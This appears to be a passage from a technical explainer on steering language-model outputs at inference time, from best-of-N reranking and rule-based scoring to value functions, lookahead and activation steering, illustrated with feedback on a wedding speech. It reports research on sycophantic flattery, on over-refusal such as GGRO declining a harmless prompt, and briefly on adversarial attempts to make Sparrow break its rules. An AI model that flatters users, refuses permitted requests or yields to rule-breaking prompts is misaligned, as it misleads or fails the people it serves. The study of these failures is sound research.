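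The limit on divergence grows by no more than about 0.7 each time N doubles, and it doesn't depend on the length of the reply. Best-of-N therefore stays close to the base model's ordinary writing, and it won't produce a string like "What???????" unless the base model does. Whether the replies become more tactful depends on the scorer and can't be inferred from a small divergence.

### Ranking by a stated norm

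Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, tested ranking on social norms directly. They collected 12,000 short stories from crowdworkers. Each story states a norm, a situation and the main character's goal, followed by one action that respects the norm, one that breaks it, and the consequence of each. A language model then had to write an action that achieved the goal and either followed or broke the norm, as instructed.

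For each story, the model sampled ten actions. A classifier trained on the same collection estimated how likely each action was to be moral or immoral, whichever the task required, and the program kept the action with the highest estimate. On 200 test items, human raters scored from 0 to 1 how well the actions followed the instruction about the norm.

| Method | Actions meant to follow the norm | Actions meant to break it | Overall |
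|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Best of ten | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Best of ten, then refinement | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Ranking improved adherence to norms while reducing the actions' coherence and fit with the character's aim by at most about one point in a hundred. It worked nearly as well for breaking norms as for following them, so the scorer alone determines whether ranking favors actions that follow norms or break them.

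The coverage formula implies that ten samples would almost always include a suitable action if each had a two-in-three chance of meeting the instruction. Yet the selected actions scored only 0.83. Either the classifier often passed over a suitable action, or for some stories the model hardly ever wrote one.

In one published example, a man wants to tire out his energetic dog, and the norm is that people should keep their pets on a leash. Ranking selected a short daily walk, which neither mentions a leash nor tires the dog. Refinement takes the best first action, predicts its likely consequences, and writes ten new actions that take the most plausible one into account. This time the selected action was to buy a leash and go for a long walk. Refinement succeeds where plain ranking cannot because it changes what the model writes as well as what the program selects.

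The classifier's results show that a scorer gains accuracy from context. Emelin and colleagues used three test sets, each built to be hard in a different way. Given only the action, the classifier was right 79% to 84% of the time. Adding the norm raised accuracy to 87–92%, and adding the situation and the character's aim as well raised it to 90–93%.

These results come from small, old models that wrote one-sentence descriptions of actions, not replies to a person. The raters had also written many of the stories the classifier was trained on, so its standard for each norm was much the same as theirs. Other raters might have seen a smaller improvement.

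### Filtering first, then ranking for quality

Chatbot developers soon applied the same idea to conversation. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google system that generated candidate replies, removed the unsafe ones and ranked the rest. The same model generated and rated the replies. After generating a reply, it was given the name of an attribute, such as "unsafe", and predicted the rating that crowdworkers would have given. Since the model had already processed the conversation and the reply, each rating required only a few extra tokens.

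Replies with a predicted safety below a threshold dropped out. The system ranked the others by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

A sensible reply makes sense in context, and a specific one would not fit many other conversations equally well. The second and third terms counter the first term's tendency to favor empty replies. A trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% for sensibleness. A scorer for tact could have the same fault, because a reply that commits to nothing rarely offends anyone.

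For the largest model, with 137 billion parameters, crowdworkers judged 94.6% of replies safe, up from 88%. Sensibleness rose from 80.2% to 92.8%, and specificity from 49.8% to 77.1%. Making the model larger had improved safety far less, since 84.8% of replies from an untuned model with 2 billion parameters were already safe.

Selection doesn't account for all of these gains. Thoppilan and colleagues had also retrained the model on 800,000 turns of conversation that its own classifiers had rated as safe and of good quality. The baseline was also a reranker, which sampled 16 replies and chose one by log-probability and length. The experiment therefore compares two ways of scoring replies, only one of them paired with a retrained generator, and doesn't measure the effect of reranking by itself.

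The safety rules concerned harm and unfair bias, but the filter could also catch some rudeness. In a test where the model played Mount Everest, the version without the filter answered a question about its height with "You are probably not worthy of such information yet." The full system gave the height. Thoppilan and colleagues still regarded politeness as a separate quality that needs its own measure, because an overly formal or informal reply can be awkward without being unsafe.

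### Combining many rules in one score

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had 23 written rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, explain how it chose among eight candidates, four of which drew on web searches. A preference model estimated how much people would like each reply. A rule model read the conversation together with one rule at a time and estimated the chance that Sparrow had followed it. The final score multiplied the two:

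$$R = \frac{e^{R_{pr}}}{e^{R_{pr}} + e^{\overline{R}_{pr}}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{rule_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

$R_{pr}$ is the preference score, $\overline{R}_{pr}$ is its average over a set of other replies, and $R_{rule_i}$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The first factor is 0.5 for a reply with an average preference score and approaches 1 for a reply with a very high one. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

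This is more lenient than a filter. Suppose the product covers all 23 rules, and a reply is certain to follow 22 of them but has a 1% chance of following the last. The geometric mean is still 0.82. If that reply's preference score is one point above average, its total is about 0.60, so it beats an average reply that follows every rule and scores 0.50. An operator who considers a rule absolute would do better with LaMDA's threshold. A formula that allows trade-offs is more suitable for a norm like "soften criticism, but do not hide it", where an honest answer may be worth some loss of gentleness.

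Glaese and colleagues found that people preferred the reranked replies for all three types of model they tried: one only prompted, one fine-tuned on good examples, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Their clearest figures are the shares of factual answers, given with evidence from the web, that raters found both plausible and supported by that evidence.

| Model | Without reranking, or with two candidates | With eight candidates |
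|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 70% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 57% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning (two candidates, then eight) | 68% | 78% |

None of these figures measures tact. The benefit of reranking varied greatly, and for the prompted model it was within the margin of error. The last row best isolates the effect of reranking, because in the first two rows reranking also changed how the system decided whether to search the web.

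The evidence that reranking helps a model follow the rules is weaker. People who deliberately tried to make the complete Sparrow system break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, but that system combined reranking with reinforcement learning. It was also no more resistant than before to attempts to draw out insults, stereotypes or microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias), and the rules against these are among the closest to ordinary manners. Glaese and colleagues suggest that this was partly because they had too little training data. To protect raters from distressing material, they had collected only 515 ratings for the rule on microaggressions, against 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions. Raters also agreed poorly about what counts as a microaggression, which limits how well any scorer can learn the rule.

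Narrow rules helped the scorer. Glaese and colleagues trained one classifier to judge each rule separately and another to judge only whether a conversation broke any rule. They tested both on pairs of conversations, one with a violation and one without. The rule-by-rule classifier gave the violating conversation the higher risk score in 85% of pairs, compared with 77% for the general one. This suggests scoring tact with separate questions, such as whether the reply mentions the main fault and whether it insults the writer, instead of a single rating for appropriateness.

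### Do current assistants still rerank?

LaMDA and Sparrow are now several generations old, and later research on sampling and selection has mostly had other aims. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) note in *When Life Gives You Samples* that this research has concentrated on English and on a few fields such as mathematics and code. A program can often check the answer in those fields, but no such check exists for a reply about a wedding speech.

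Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, gives the most explicit account of reranking in a consumer product. It describes Gemini drafting several versions of a response, checking each against safety guidelines, ranking the remaining ones by quality and showing the highest-scoring. This is essentially LaMDA's sequence. According to *Use Gemini Apps*, an undated Google help page, the app has also let people read the drafts it did not choose for some prompts. Neither page shows that Gemini still works this way in late 2026, several models later.

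OpenAI reported that ChatGPT offered a setting for GPT-5, released in 2025, with parallel test-time compute, meaning the model works on several attempts at once. The setting could use best-of-N, but a system can also take a vote among the attempts, which suits questions with one right answer, or have a model merge them into a new reply. Developers also have a reason to move the scorer from generation into training. As Glaese and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning with the same reward models takes a lot of computation once but adds none to each reply, and a company can still rerank the trained model's output.

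## Do the two approaches aim at the same replies?

Researchers often analyse logit manipulation and reranking as different ways to solve the same problem, which is to raise the average score of the replies while staying close to the base model. This problem has a single exact solution, so researchers can calculate how far each method falls short of it.

### The shared target

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the base model's probability of writing the complete reply $y$ to the prompt $x$, and let $r(x, y)$ be the reply's score. The solution multiplies each reply's probability by an exponential of its score and then rescales:

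$$p_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x, y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x, y')}$$

This is the formula for adding a bonus to a logit, applied to whole replies instead of tokens. It is usually called the exponentially tilted distribution. As $\lambda$ grows, it concentrates on the highest-scoring replies.

To see why nothing does better, take any other distribution $q$ over replies. Writing out the definition of KL divergence gives

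$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q[r] - KL(q \,\|\, p) = \log Z - KL(q \,\|\, p_\lambda)$$

The left side is the quantity to maximise, which is $\lambda$ times the average score, minus the divergence from the base model. On the right, $\log Z$ does not depend on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum occurs only at $q = p_\lambda$. No distribution with the same or smaller divergence from the base model therefore has a higher average score than $p_\lambda$.

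*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) also proves a kind of converse. If a method's divergence from the base model is no greater than the target's, and its average score falls short of the target's by $\varepsilon$, its divergence from the target is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. A method that nearly matches the target's score at the same divergence must therefore produce much the same replies.

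### The target for the wedding speech

Suppose half of a chatbot's replies about the fourteen-minute wedding speech open critically and half open with praise. Of the critical ones, 30% turn into tactful criticism, which scores 2, and 70% stay blunt and score 0. The replies that open with praise all end as flattery, which scores 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is:

| Reply | Base probability | Score | Base probability × $e^{\text{score}}$ | Target probability |
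|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactful | 0.15 | 2 | 1.11 | 39% |
| Flattering | 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | 48% |
| Blunt | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 12% |

Flattery remains the most common reply even though tactful criticism scores higher, because the base model writes flattery more than three times as often. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 makes the target give the tactful reply 98% of the time.

### What a token-by-token method needs

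The token-level rule that Mudgal and colleagues derived gives each possible next token a bonus of $\lambda$ times the average score of the replies that could follow. After a critical opening, that average is $0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.6$. After praise it is 1. If a single token decides the opening, then with $\lambda = 1$ the chance of a critical one is

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{0.6}}{0.5\,e^{0.6} + 0.5\,e^{1}} \approx 0.40$$

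The rule then steers the rest of the reply. After a critical opening, it raises the chance of a tactful ending from 30% to

$$\frac{0.3\,e^{2}}{0.3\,e^{2} + 0.7} \approx 0.76$$

Multiplying the two gives a tactful reply 30.5% of the time, compared with 39% under the target. Flattery rises from 50% without steering to 60%.

Steering harder makes the result worse. At $\lambda = 5$, the rule produces the tactful reply 12% of the time, less than the base model's 15%, and flattery 88% of the time.

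The error arises because the rule values the critical opening by averaging over the base model's continuations, as if steering stopped after the opening. Only 30% of critical openings would end well without further steering, but steering continues, and 76% do. The rule therefore undervalues any opening whose outcomes vary widely. Mudgal and colleagues' proof is correct for the problem they set, which weighs score against movement one token at a time. They note that this problem is more restrictive than the one for whole replies.

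To reach the target exactly, the program has to average the exponentials of the scores and then take the logarithm:

$$V_\lambda(x, y_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\left[\, e^{\lambda r(x, y)} \mid y \text{ begins with } y_{1:t} \,\right]$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the critical opening now has a value of $\log(0.3\,e^2 + 0.7) \approx 1.07$, slightly more than the 1 for praise. The probability of the critical opening becomes 52%, and 76% of 52% is the target's 39%. The rule works for replies of any length. At each step it multiplies the base model's probability by the ratio of $e^{\lambda V_\lambda}$ after the token to $e^{\lambda V_\lambda}$ before it. The intermediate values cancel over a complete reply, so the reply's probability is $p(y \mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)} / Z$.

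FUDGE's rule is the special case where the score is the logarithm of a classifier's probability and $\lambda = 1$. The exponential then undoes the logarithm, so the correct weight for an opening is the average probability that the finished reply has the wanted attribute. FUDGE trains its classifier to predict this average. The result is exact only if the classifier correctly predicts how the base model's own continuations turn out.

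*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a steering method on the corrected value and illustrates the problem with a choice between two branches. One always leads to a score of 0.1. The other leads to a score of 1 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.05. As $\lambda$ grows, the average-score rule converges on the first branch, which scores 0.1, while the corrected rule converges on the second branch and the reply there that scores 1.

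They then compared both rules on mathematics problems, using Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

| Test and model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy, average score | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL, average score | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic), Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| MATH (competition problems), Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

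Q♯ was only slightly more accurate but moved the model less than half as far. Some of the difference may come from training, because Zhou and colleagues also changed how the value network learns. These tests measured only whether the answer was right, so they don't show how much the correction would help with tact.

### How close best-of-N comes

Best-of-N has no $\lambda$ and ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it has no obvious reason to match the target. Its exact probabilities follow from the same reasoning about ranks that gives the limit on its KL divergence. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the base model's replies that score no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the share that score strictly lower. When every reply has a different score, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives the chance of sending $y$ as

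$$F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

The same formula works for the three kinds of reply in the example, because each kind has its own score. The chance of a tactful reply is $1 - 0.85^N$, or 28% for N = 2 and 48% for N = 4. The chance of flattery is $0.85^N - 0.35^N$. The table compares these results with those of the other methods. Its last column shows the highest average score any method could reach at the same KL divergence.

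| Method | Tactful | Flattering | Blunt | KL | Average score | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.0% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Target, $\lambda = 1$ | 39.3% | 48.2% | 12.4% | 0.23 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Token-level, average score, $\lambda = 1$ | 30.5% | 59.9% | 9.6% | 0.20 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Best-of-2 | 27.8% | 60.0% | 12.3% | 0.15 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| Best-of-4 | 47.8% | 50.7% | 1.5% | 0.51 | 1.46 | 1.49 |

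Best-of-N comes within 0.03 points of the highest possible score, but with a different mix of replies. At the same divergence as best-of-4, the tilted distribution would send the tactful reply 55% of the time, flattery 39% and the blunt reply 6%. Best-of-4 almost never sends the blunt reply and sends flattery more often. *Theoretical guarantees* contains a similar three-output example, in which the two sets of distributions look very different but their curves of win rate against divergence almost coincide. Two systems can therefore look equally good on such a curve and still differ in how often they send each reply to the person with the speech.

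The mismatch usually shrinks when there are many possible replies. In simulations with random probabilities and scores, Yang and colleagues gave best-of-N and the target the same limit on divergence from the base model. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two was at most 0.01 for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the divergence per token between best-of-N and the target approaches zero as replies get longer. The proof assumes that each token is independent of the ones before it and that a reply's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to text in which each token depends on a limited number of preceding tokens. It still requires the score to be a sum of local scores, and tact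 cannot be scored that way. The sentence "The story about the missed train is lovely" can belong to a tactful reply or a flattering one, depending on whether the reply later mentions the length.

In both proofs, N also grows exponentially with the reply's length. If the target's divergence is 0.1 per token, a 100-token reply needs $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, samples. The theorems make best-of-N's good results less surprising, but they don't guarantee that 16 samples will come close to the target.

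For a fixed N, the two distributions can match exactly under one condition. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a reply with rank $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$, while the target multiplies it by $e^{\lambda r}$. The two factors are equal when

$$r = b + \frac{N-1}{\lambda} \log u$$

where $b$ is the highest possible score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, when no two outputs have the same score, this is the only case in which the distributions coincide. Developers train a scorer to rank replies correctly, and nothing in that training makes its scores follow this particular curve.

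Other ways of choosing among whole replies do reach the target. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes rejection sampling, which draws one reply, keeps it with probability $e^{\lambda(r - r_{max})}$, where $r_{max}$ is the highest possible score, and otherwise draws again. In the wedding example with $\lambda = 1$, the system would always keep a tactful reply, but would keep flattery 37% of the time and a blunt reply 14% of the time. The results match the target exactly, after 2.6 draws on average. The method requires knowing the highest possible score, and a larger $\lambda$ means more draws. Soft best-of-N also approaches the target if N grows while $\lambda$ stays fixed.

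In theory, both approaches can aim at exactly the same replies, but in practice a token-level method also has to estimate how well a reply will fit social norms before the reply is complete.

### Scores for unfinished replies

Many token-level methods score fragments with a reward model that was trained only on complete replies. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a fragment's score predicts the finished reply's score. They generated many replies to one prompt and scored each reply twice, once in full and once cut off after a third of its length. The two scores barely correlated. Cutting at the end of a complete phrase or sentence raised the correlation only slightly.

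The scores also jumped from one sentence to the next. In an explanation of how to estimate variance, the score fell by 6.1 points when the reply had introduced a formula but not yet given it, then rose by 4.1 points two lines later, when the reply began to define the symbols. A reader would see one ordinary explanation throughout. Feedback on a speech could have the same problem, since "The speech is too long, though" sounds harsh until the suggested cut follows.

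Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They end a fragment where the model becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen at the start of a new unit of meaning. An ordinary reward model could tell good replies from bad nearly as accurately from these fragments as from complete replies, and fragment scores correlated strongly with final scores. Qiu and colleagues cut fragments the same way but still found only a weak correlation.

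The two tests may have measured different things. Li and colleagues used a preference dataset with many prompts, and some prompts probably lead to higher scores than others whatever the reply. That alone would make fragment scores correlate with final scores. Steering has to compare several openings for the same prompt. Qiu and colleagues tested this, but only on a single prompt, which is weak evidence.

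A weak correlation also doesn't prove that the scorer is bad, because much of a reply is still undecided after its opening. In the wedding example, a perfect forecast would be 0.6 for the critical opening and 1 for praise, and those values would correlate with the final scores at only about 0.29.

Qiu and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment that changed only the scorer. Their system writes replies in stages and continues only the most promising fragments. When an ordinary reward model chose the fragments, GPT-4 preferred the result to best-of-128 in 51% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the length limit, hardly better than chance. They then scored each fragment by how much more likely preference training had made its tokens in another model, giving more weight to early tokens. The share rose to 64% with a limit of 192 tokens and 62% with a limit of 384. The choice of scorer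 clearly mattered at these limits, but with a limit of 768 tokens the share was back to 51%.

### Average ending or best ending?

Training a value function on the openings of replies avoids using a scorer on text it wasn't trained to score. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, argue that several such methods still prefer the wrong openings. In their example, one opening leads with equal probability to a reply scoring 6 or one scoring −6, while another always leads to a reply scoring 4. A method that values each opening by the average score of its replies rates the first at 0 and the second at 4, so it favours the second, although only the first can lead to the best reply.

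They prove a similar result for PARGS. It learns to avoid the opening of the best reply if that opening also begins many rejected replies in the training data, as a critical opening easily could.

Rashid and colleagues propose valuing each opening by its best possible ending. In the wedding example, this makes the critical opening worth 2, and with $\lambda = 1$ the tactful reply appears 56% of the time. But the rule overvalues openings because it ignores how rarely the base model writes the best ending. An opening that leads to a superb reply once in a million times is valued as if it always did. At a divergence of 0.44, the rule reaches an average score of 1.38 in the example, while the tilted distribution would reach 1.44.

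The log-average-exponential value lies between the average score and the best possible score, approaching the average as $\lambda$ approaches zero and the best as $\lambda$ grows without limit. For the critical opening, the average is 0.6, the best is 2 and the log-average-exponential value at $\lambda = 1$ is 1.07. Rashid and colleagues object to any value that depends on the base model, because steering is supposed to improve that model. Their objection holds if staying close to the base model doesn't matter. If it does matter, the value has to reflect what the base model is likely to write.

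A value function can therefore correct the preference for safe but mediocre openings if it learns to predict the right quantity from suitable text. Zhou and colleagues train theirs on replies that the steered model begins and the base model finishes. Steering makes some openings far more common, and a network trained only on the base model's text may score them inaccurately. Their network predicts the whole range of likely scores instead of one average, so an operator can change $\lambda$ without retraining it.

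Training cannot remove the scorer's errors, because the value function learns to predict the scorer's output. Training also works poorly when good endings are rare. If only one in a hundred continuations of a critical opening were tactful, a sample of 20 would include no tactful one about 82% of the time, and the training data would then make the opening look worthless.

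## What other methods act during generation?

A program can also act on stretches of text longer than one token but shorter than a full reply, or change the network's internal activity instead of its output. These methods differ in what they score and when they score it.

| Method | What it scores | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Blockwise selection | Several short continuations | After every few tokens |
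| Lookahead | A draft of what would follow each possible token | Before each token |
| Rewinding | Passages the model has already written | After each passage, with the option of going back |
| Selective intervention | Varies with the method | Only where the base model is uncertain |
| Activation steering | Nothing, because the developer computes the change in advance | While the network processes the text |

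### Blockwise selection

Mudgal and colleagues also used their value function to choose among short continuations. The program samples K continuations of M tokens each from the base model, keeps the one with the highest value and repeats until the reply is complete:

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z \in \{z_1, \dots, z_K\}} V(x, y_{1:t}, z)$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the sampled continuations. If M is the length of the whole reply, this is best-of-N. With shorter blocks, the program chooses many times instead of once for the same amount of generated text.

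In a test that rewarded only longer replies, blockwise selection with K = 6 matched both the length and the KL divergence of best-of-50. Mudgal and colleagues report that it needed up to ten times fewer samples. But on helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality, which take more judgment to measure than length, blockwise selection did not match best-of-N at the same divergence. The tenfold reduction may therefore not apply to tact, which also requires judgment.

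*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies blockwise selection to goals that can conflict. Its method, RMOD, trains a value function for each goal. At every block, RMOD gives the most weight to the goals with the lowest predicted scores, then picks the continuation with the highest weighted total. When someone asked a chatbot about the ugliest part of its body, equal weights produced a harmless but unhelpful reply (1.88 for harmlessness, −0.35 for helpfulness). RMOD's reply scored 1.41 for harmlessness and 1.15 for helpfulness.

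The RMOD paper compared blockwise selection with best-of-N on 1,024 dialogue prompts, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It measured worst-case reward, which is the lower of the scores on the two goals. RMOD scored 0.95 when it chose among blocks of 16 tokens with K = 4, and 0.80 when it chose among 16 complete replies. With equal weights on the two goals, blockwise selection scored 0.82 and best-of-N scored 0.71, so the advantage of short blocks didn't depend on RMOD's weighting.

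Part of this advantage came from moving further from the base model, since the upper limit on KL divergence was about three times as high for the blockwise replies. The advantage also shrank when GPT-4o judged the replies. RMOD with K = 16 beat the unsteered model on the worse of the two goals in 59.1% of comparisons, compared with 58.5% for best-of-16 using the helpfulness reward alone.

The two teams also report different effects of block size, but they compared settings differently. At equal divergence, Mudgal and colleagues got better results from larger blocks, up to 32 tokens, the largest size they tried. Son and colleagues held K fixed, which lets shorter blocks move the model further from its original distribution, and found that win rates fell as blocks grew from 16 to 256 tokens. On a second dataset, Son and colleagues found the largest gains at 16 and 32 tokens. They suggest that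 value functions struggle to tell very short blocks apart.

The wedding example shows how much blockwise selection depends on its value function. As before, half of the base model's openings are critical, and 30% of those lead to a tactful reply. If the value function uses average scores, a critical opening has a value of 0.6 and praise has a value of 1. With K = 4, the program then picks a critical opening only when all four samples are critical. It ends with a tactful reply 5% of the time, compared with 48% for best-of-4.

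With the log-average-exponential value, the critical opening is worth 1.07, and the tactful share jumps to 71%. The program always keeps the highest-valued block, so a small change in value can reverse its choice. But the program also sends a blunt reply 23% of the time, compared with 1.5% for best-of-4, because once it has kept a critical opening, it cannot go back to praise if all four endings turn out blunt.

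### Lookahead and rewinding

Lookahead gives the scorer more text to read before the program commits to a token. For each likely next token $v$, the program drafts a continuation $d_v$ and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\log P(v \mid x, y_{1:t}) + \lambda\, r(x, y_{1:t}, v, d_v)$$

The first term is the token's log-probability, and the second is the score $r$ of the text including the draft, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The program then adds the token to the reply and makes new drafts for the next token. *DeAL* (2024) presents generation as a search in which the base model gives each step's probability and a heuristic rates where the step could lead. The paper acknowledges that researchers had already studied lookahead widely, and proposes using it alongside training as an additional layer of alignment.

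Here is how lookahead might work on a reply that begins "Your speech is", with invented drafts and scores and $\lambda = 2$:

| Next token | Log-probability | Draft | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | −0.41 | "wonderful! Don't change a word." | 1 | 1.59 |
| long | −1.41 | "long, but the train story is lovely. Aim for six minutes." | 2 | 2.59 |
| terrible | −2.41 | "terrible." | 0 | −2.41 |

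The program picks "long", although "wonderful" is much more likely. But the choice depends on the draft. If the draft after "long" had been "long and the guests will be bored", with a score of 0, the program would have picked "wonderful". A single draft shows only one possible ending, and a very short draft still gives the scorer an unfinished reply. Using more drafts or longer ones reduces these problems, but the program has to generate them for every token it considers.

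*RAIN* (2023) uses rewinding to undo choices during generation, which plain sampling cannot do. It arranges possible continuations in a tree, where each branch point holds a short sequence of tokens. It alternates between searching forward and going back to try another branch, while the model rates its own text without any change to its weights.

In the wedding case, RAIN could generate "It's wonderful! Don't change a word", give it a low rating, then go back and try a critical opening. This only works if the model rates flattery as a fault. If the model flatters because it treats flattery as good feedback, RAIN would keep the first opening.

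### Intervening only where the model is uncertain

Most tokens in a reply do little to determine its tone, so some methods leave them alone. GGRO, the method in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, intervenes only where the base model is unsure what comes next. It measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_v P(v) \log P(v)$$

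Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. In the safety and helpfulness tests, GGRO intervened when entropy exceeded 1.5, about the entropy of a choice among four or five equally likely tokens.

GGRO divides the reply into segments at these uncertain positions. After writing a segment, it uses the gradient of a reward model to find a different first token that should raise the segment's score. It inserts that token and has the base model write the segment again. After up to eight attempts, it keeps the highest-scoring version. Because GGRO uses the reward model to find tokens as well as to rate text, it can produce replies that the base model would rarely begin by itself.

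Lin and Zhang tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful requests and a reply that already began "Sure, I can help with that." The unsteered model gave an unsafe answer 54% of the time, compared with 34% for best-of-64 and 26% for GGRO. In a separate run on these requests, nudges made up about 10% of the tokens. Removing the gradient, so that the base model proposed every segment, raised the share of unsafe answers from 26% to 38%. The nudges therefore reduced unsafe answers beyond what repeated selection achieved alone.

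The advantage was much smaller for ordinary conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose GGRO's reply in 45.3% of comparisons and best-of-64's in 44.7%, with the rest tied. GGRO also refused 3.6% of harmless prompts, including one that asked for Minnie Mouse's home address. Best-of-64 refused 0.4%, though the unsteered model refused 6%.

The safety test resembles a reply about the speech that has already begun "It's wonderful!" If the model were unsure how to continue, GGRO might use a reward model for tact to add "But", and the base model could then mention the fourteen minutes. If the model were confident that "Don't change a word" came next, GGRO would not intervene, so a method triggered by uncertainty can miss habitual flattery.

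Another selective method gets its suggestions from a second language model. In nudging, an earlier technique, a small model trained to follow instructions supplies the next token whenever the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, found that this help often did harm. Their alternative, BlendIn, uses a threshold of 0.4 and mixes the two models' probabilities:

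$$P_{blend}(v) = \alpha P_g(v) + (1 - \alpha) P_b(v)$$

$P_g$ comes from the guiding model and $P_b$ from the base model. The weight $\alpha$ is mainly the guiding model's top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities, plus a small bonus if the guiding model's first choice is also plausible under the base model. The program then picks the token with the highest blended probability.

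For the wedding speech, suppose the guide gives "perfect" 40% and "long" 30%, while the base model gives them 5% and 35%. Nudging would pick "perfect", the guide's most likely word. BlendIn sets $\alpha$ at about 0.54, which gives "long" 32% and "perfect" 24%, so it picks "long". But $\alpha$ measures the guide's confidence, not the quality of its choice, so BlendIn would still pick "perfect" if the guide gave it a very high probability.

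The experiments show that guidance can make a model perform worse. On 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Gemma 2 9B scored 58% alone and the small Qwen model that guided it scored 48%. With nudging, the pair scored 40%, worse than either model alone, and BlendIn raised this only to 42%. Across nine models, results tended to be worse when the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of six benchmarks.

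Poor guidance seems to cause frequent intervention more than the reverse. Bad suggestions can leave the base model continuing unfamiliar text, where it becomes uncertain again and triggers more guidance. When Gan and colleagues capped guidance at 15% of tokens, scores on school arithmetic fell for all four pairs of models.

BlendIn's gains were small. Its largest relative improvement over nudging, 50%, was a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark. On the full benchmark, the same pair scored 0.90 with both methods. Across the full tests, gains ranged from 0% to 4% and were often not statistically significant.

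### Activation steering

Each layer of a language model outputs long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer processes. Activation steering changes these numbers, and the rest of the network computes new logits from them. PPLM, the early method that computes a gradient at every step, also changes activations, but later methods usually prepare a fixed change in advance.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, needed only two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is the steering vector, which they add to the activations for the user's prompt:

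$$h' = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the activations from the two prompts, and $c$ sets the strength. Without steering, a model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." This continuation is friendlier but doesn't make sense as a reason for hatred. The same vector could turn criticism of the wedding speech into praise.

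A better vector for feedback would contrast honest answers with flattering ones. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) computes one for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Its benchmark makes the model choose between a well-reasoned answer and a sycophantic one to each question. In one item, a manager asks whether to give a colleague who did poor work a positive review because the colleague was going through a divorce.

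Researchers recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-7B on 45 items, once with the right choice filled in and once with the wrong one. They averaged the differences at layer 20 of 28 to get a vector, then added it at every token while the model answered 45 new items. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%.

The gain is about four items, and the kind of error also changed. Hedged sycophancy, which avoids disagreement through cautious wording, rose from 27% of the errors before steering (about four cases) to 64% after (about seven). Steering therefore removed obvious emotional agreement but left more evasive answers. For the speech, that might mean fewer replies like "It's wonderful!" and more like "It could perhaps be a touch shorter, but many people enjoy a long speech."

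Pandey and colleagues also tried prompts that targeted each model's typical errors, for example by telling it to "ignore all user sentiment". Three models mostly failed to answer in the required format. Among the other nine, accuracy fell for six, stayed the same for two and rose for one. Gemma 2 27B dropped from 93% to 61%. But these were different models answering a different set of 75 items, and nobody tested the prompts on the Qwen model. The results show that a badly designed prompt can lower accuracy, but not that activation steering works better than prompting. The test also measures which answer a model prefers, which is closer to scoring candidate replies than to writing tactful feedback.

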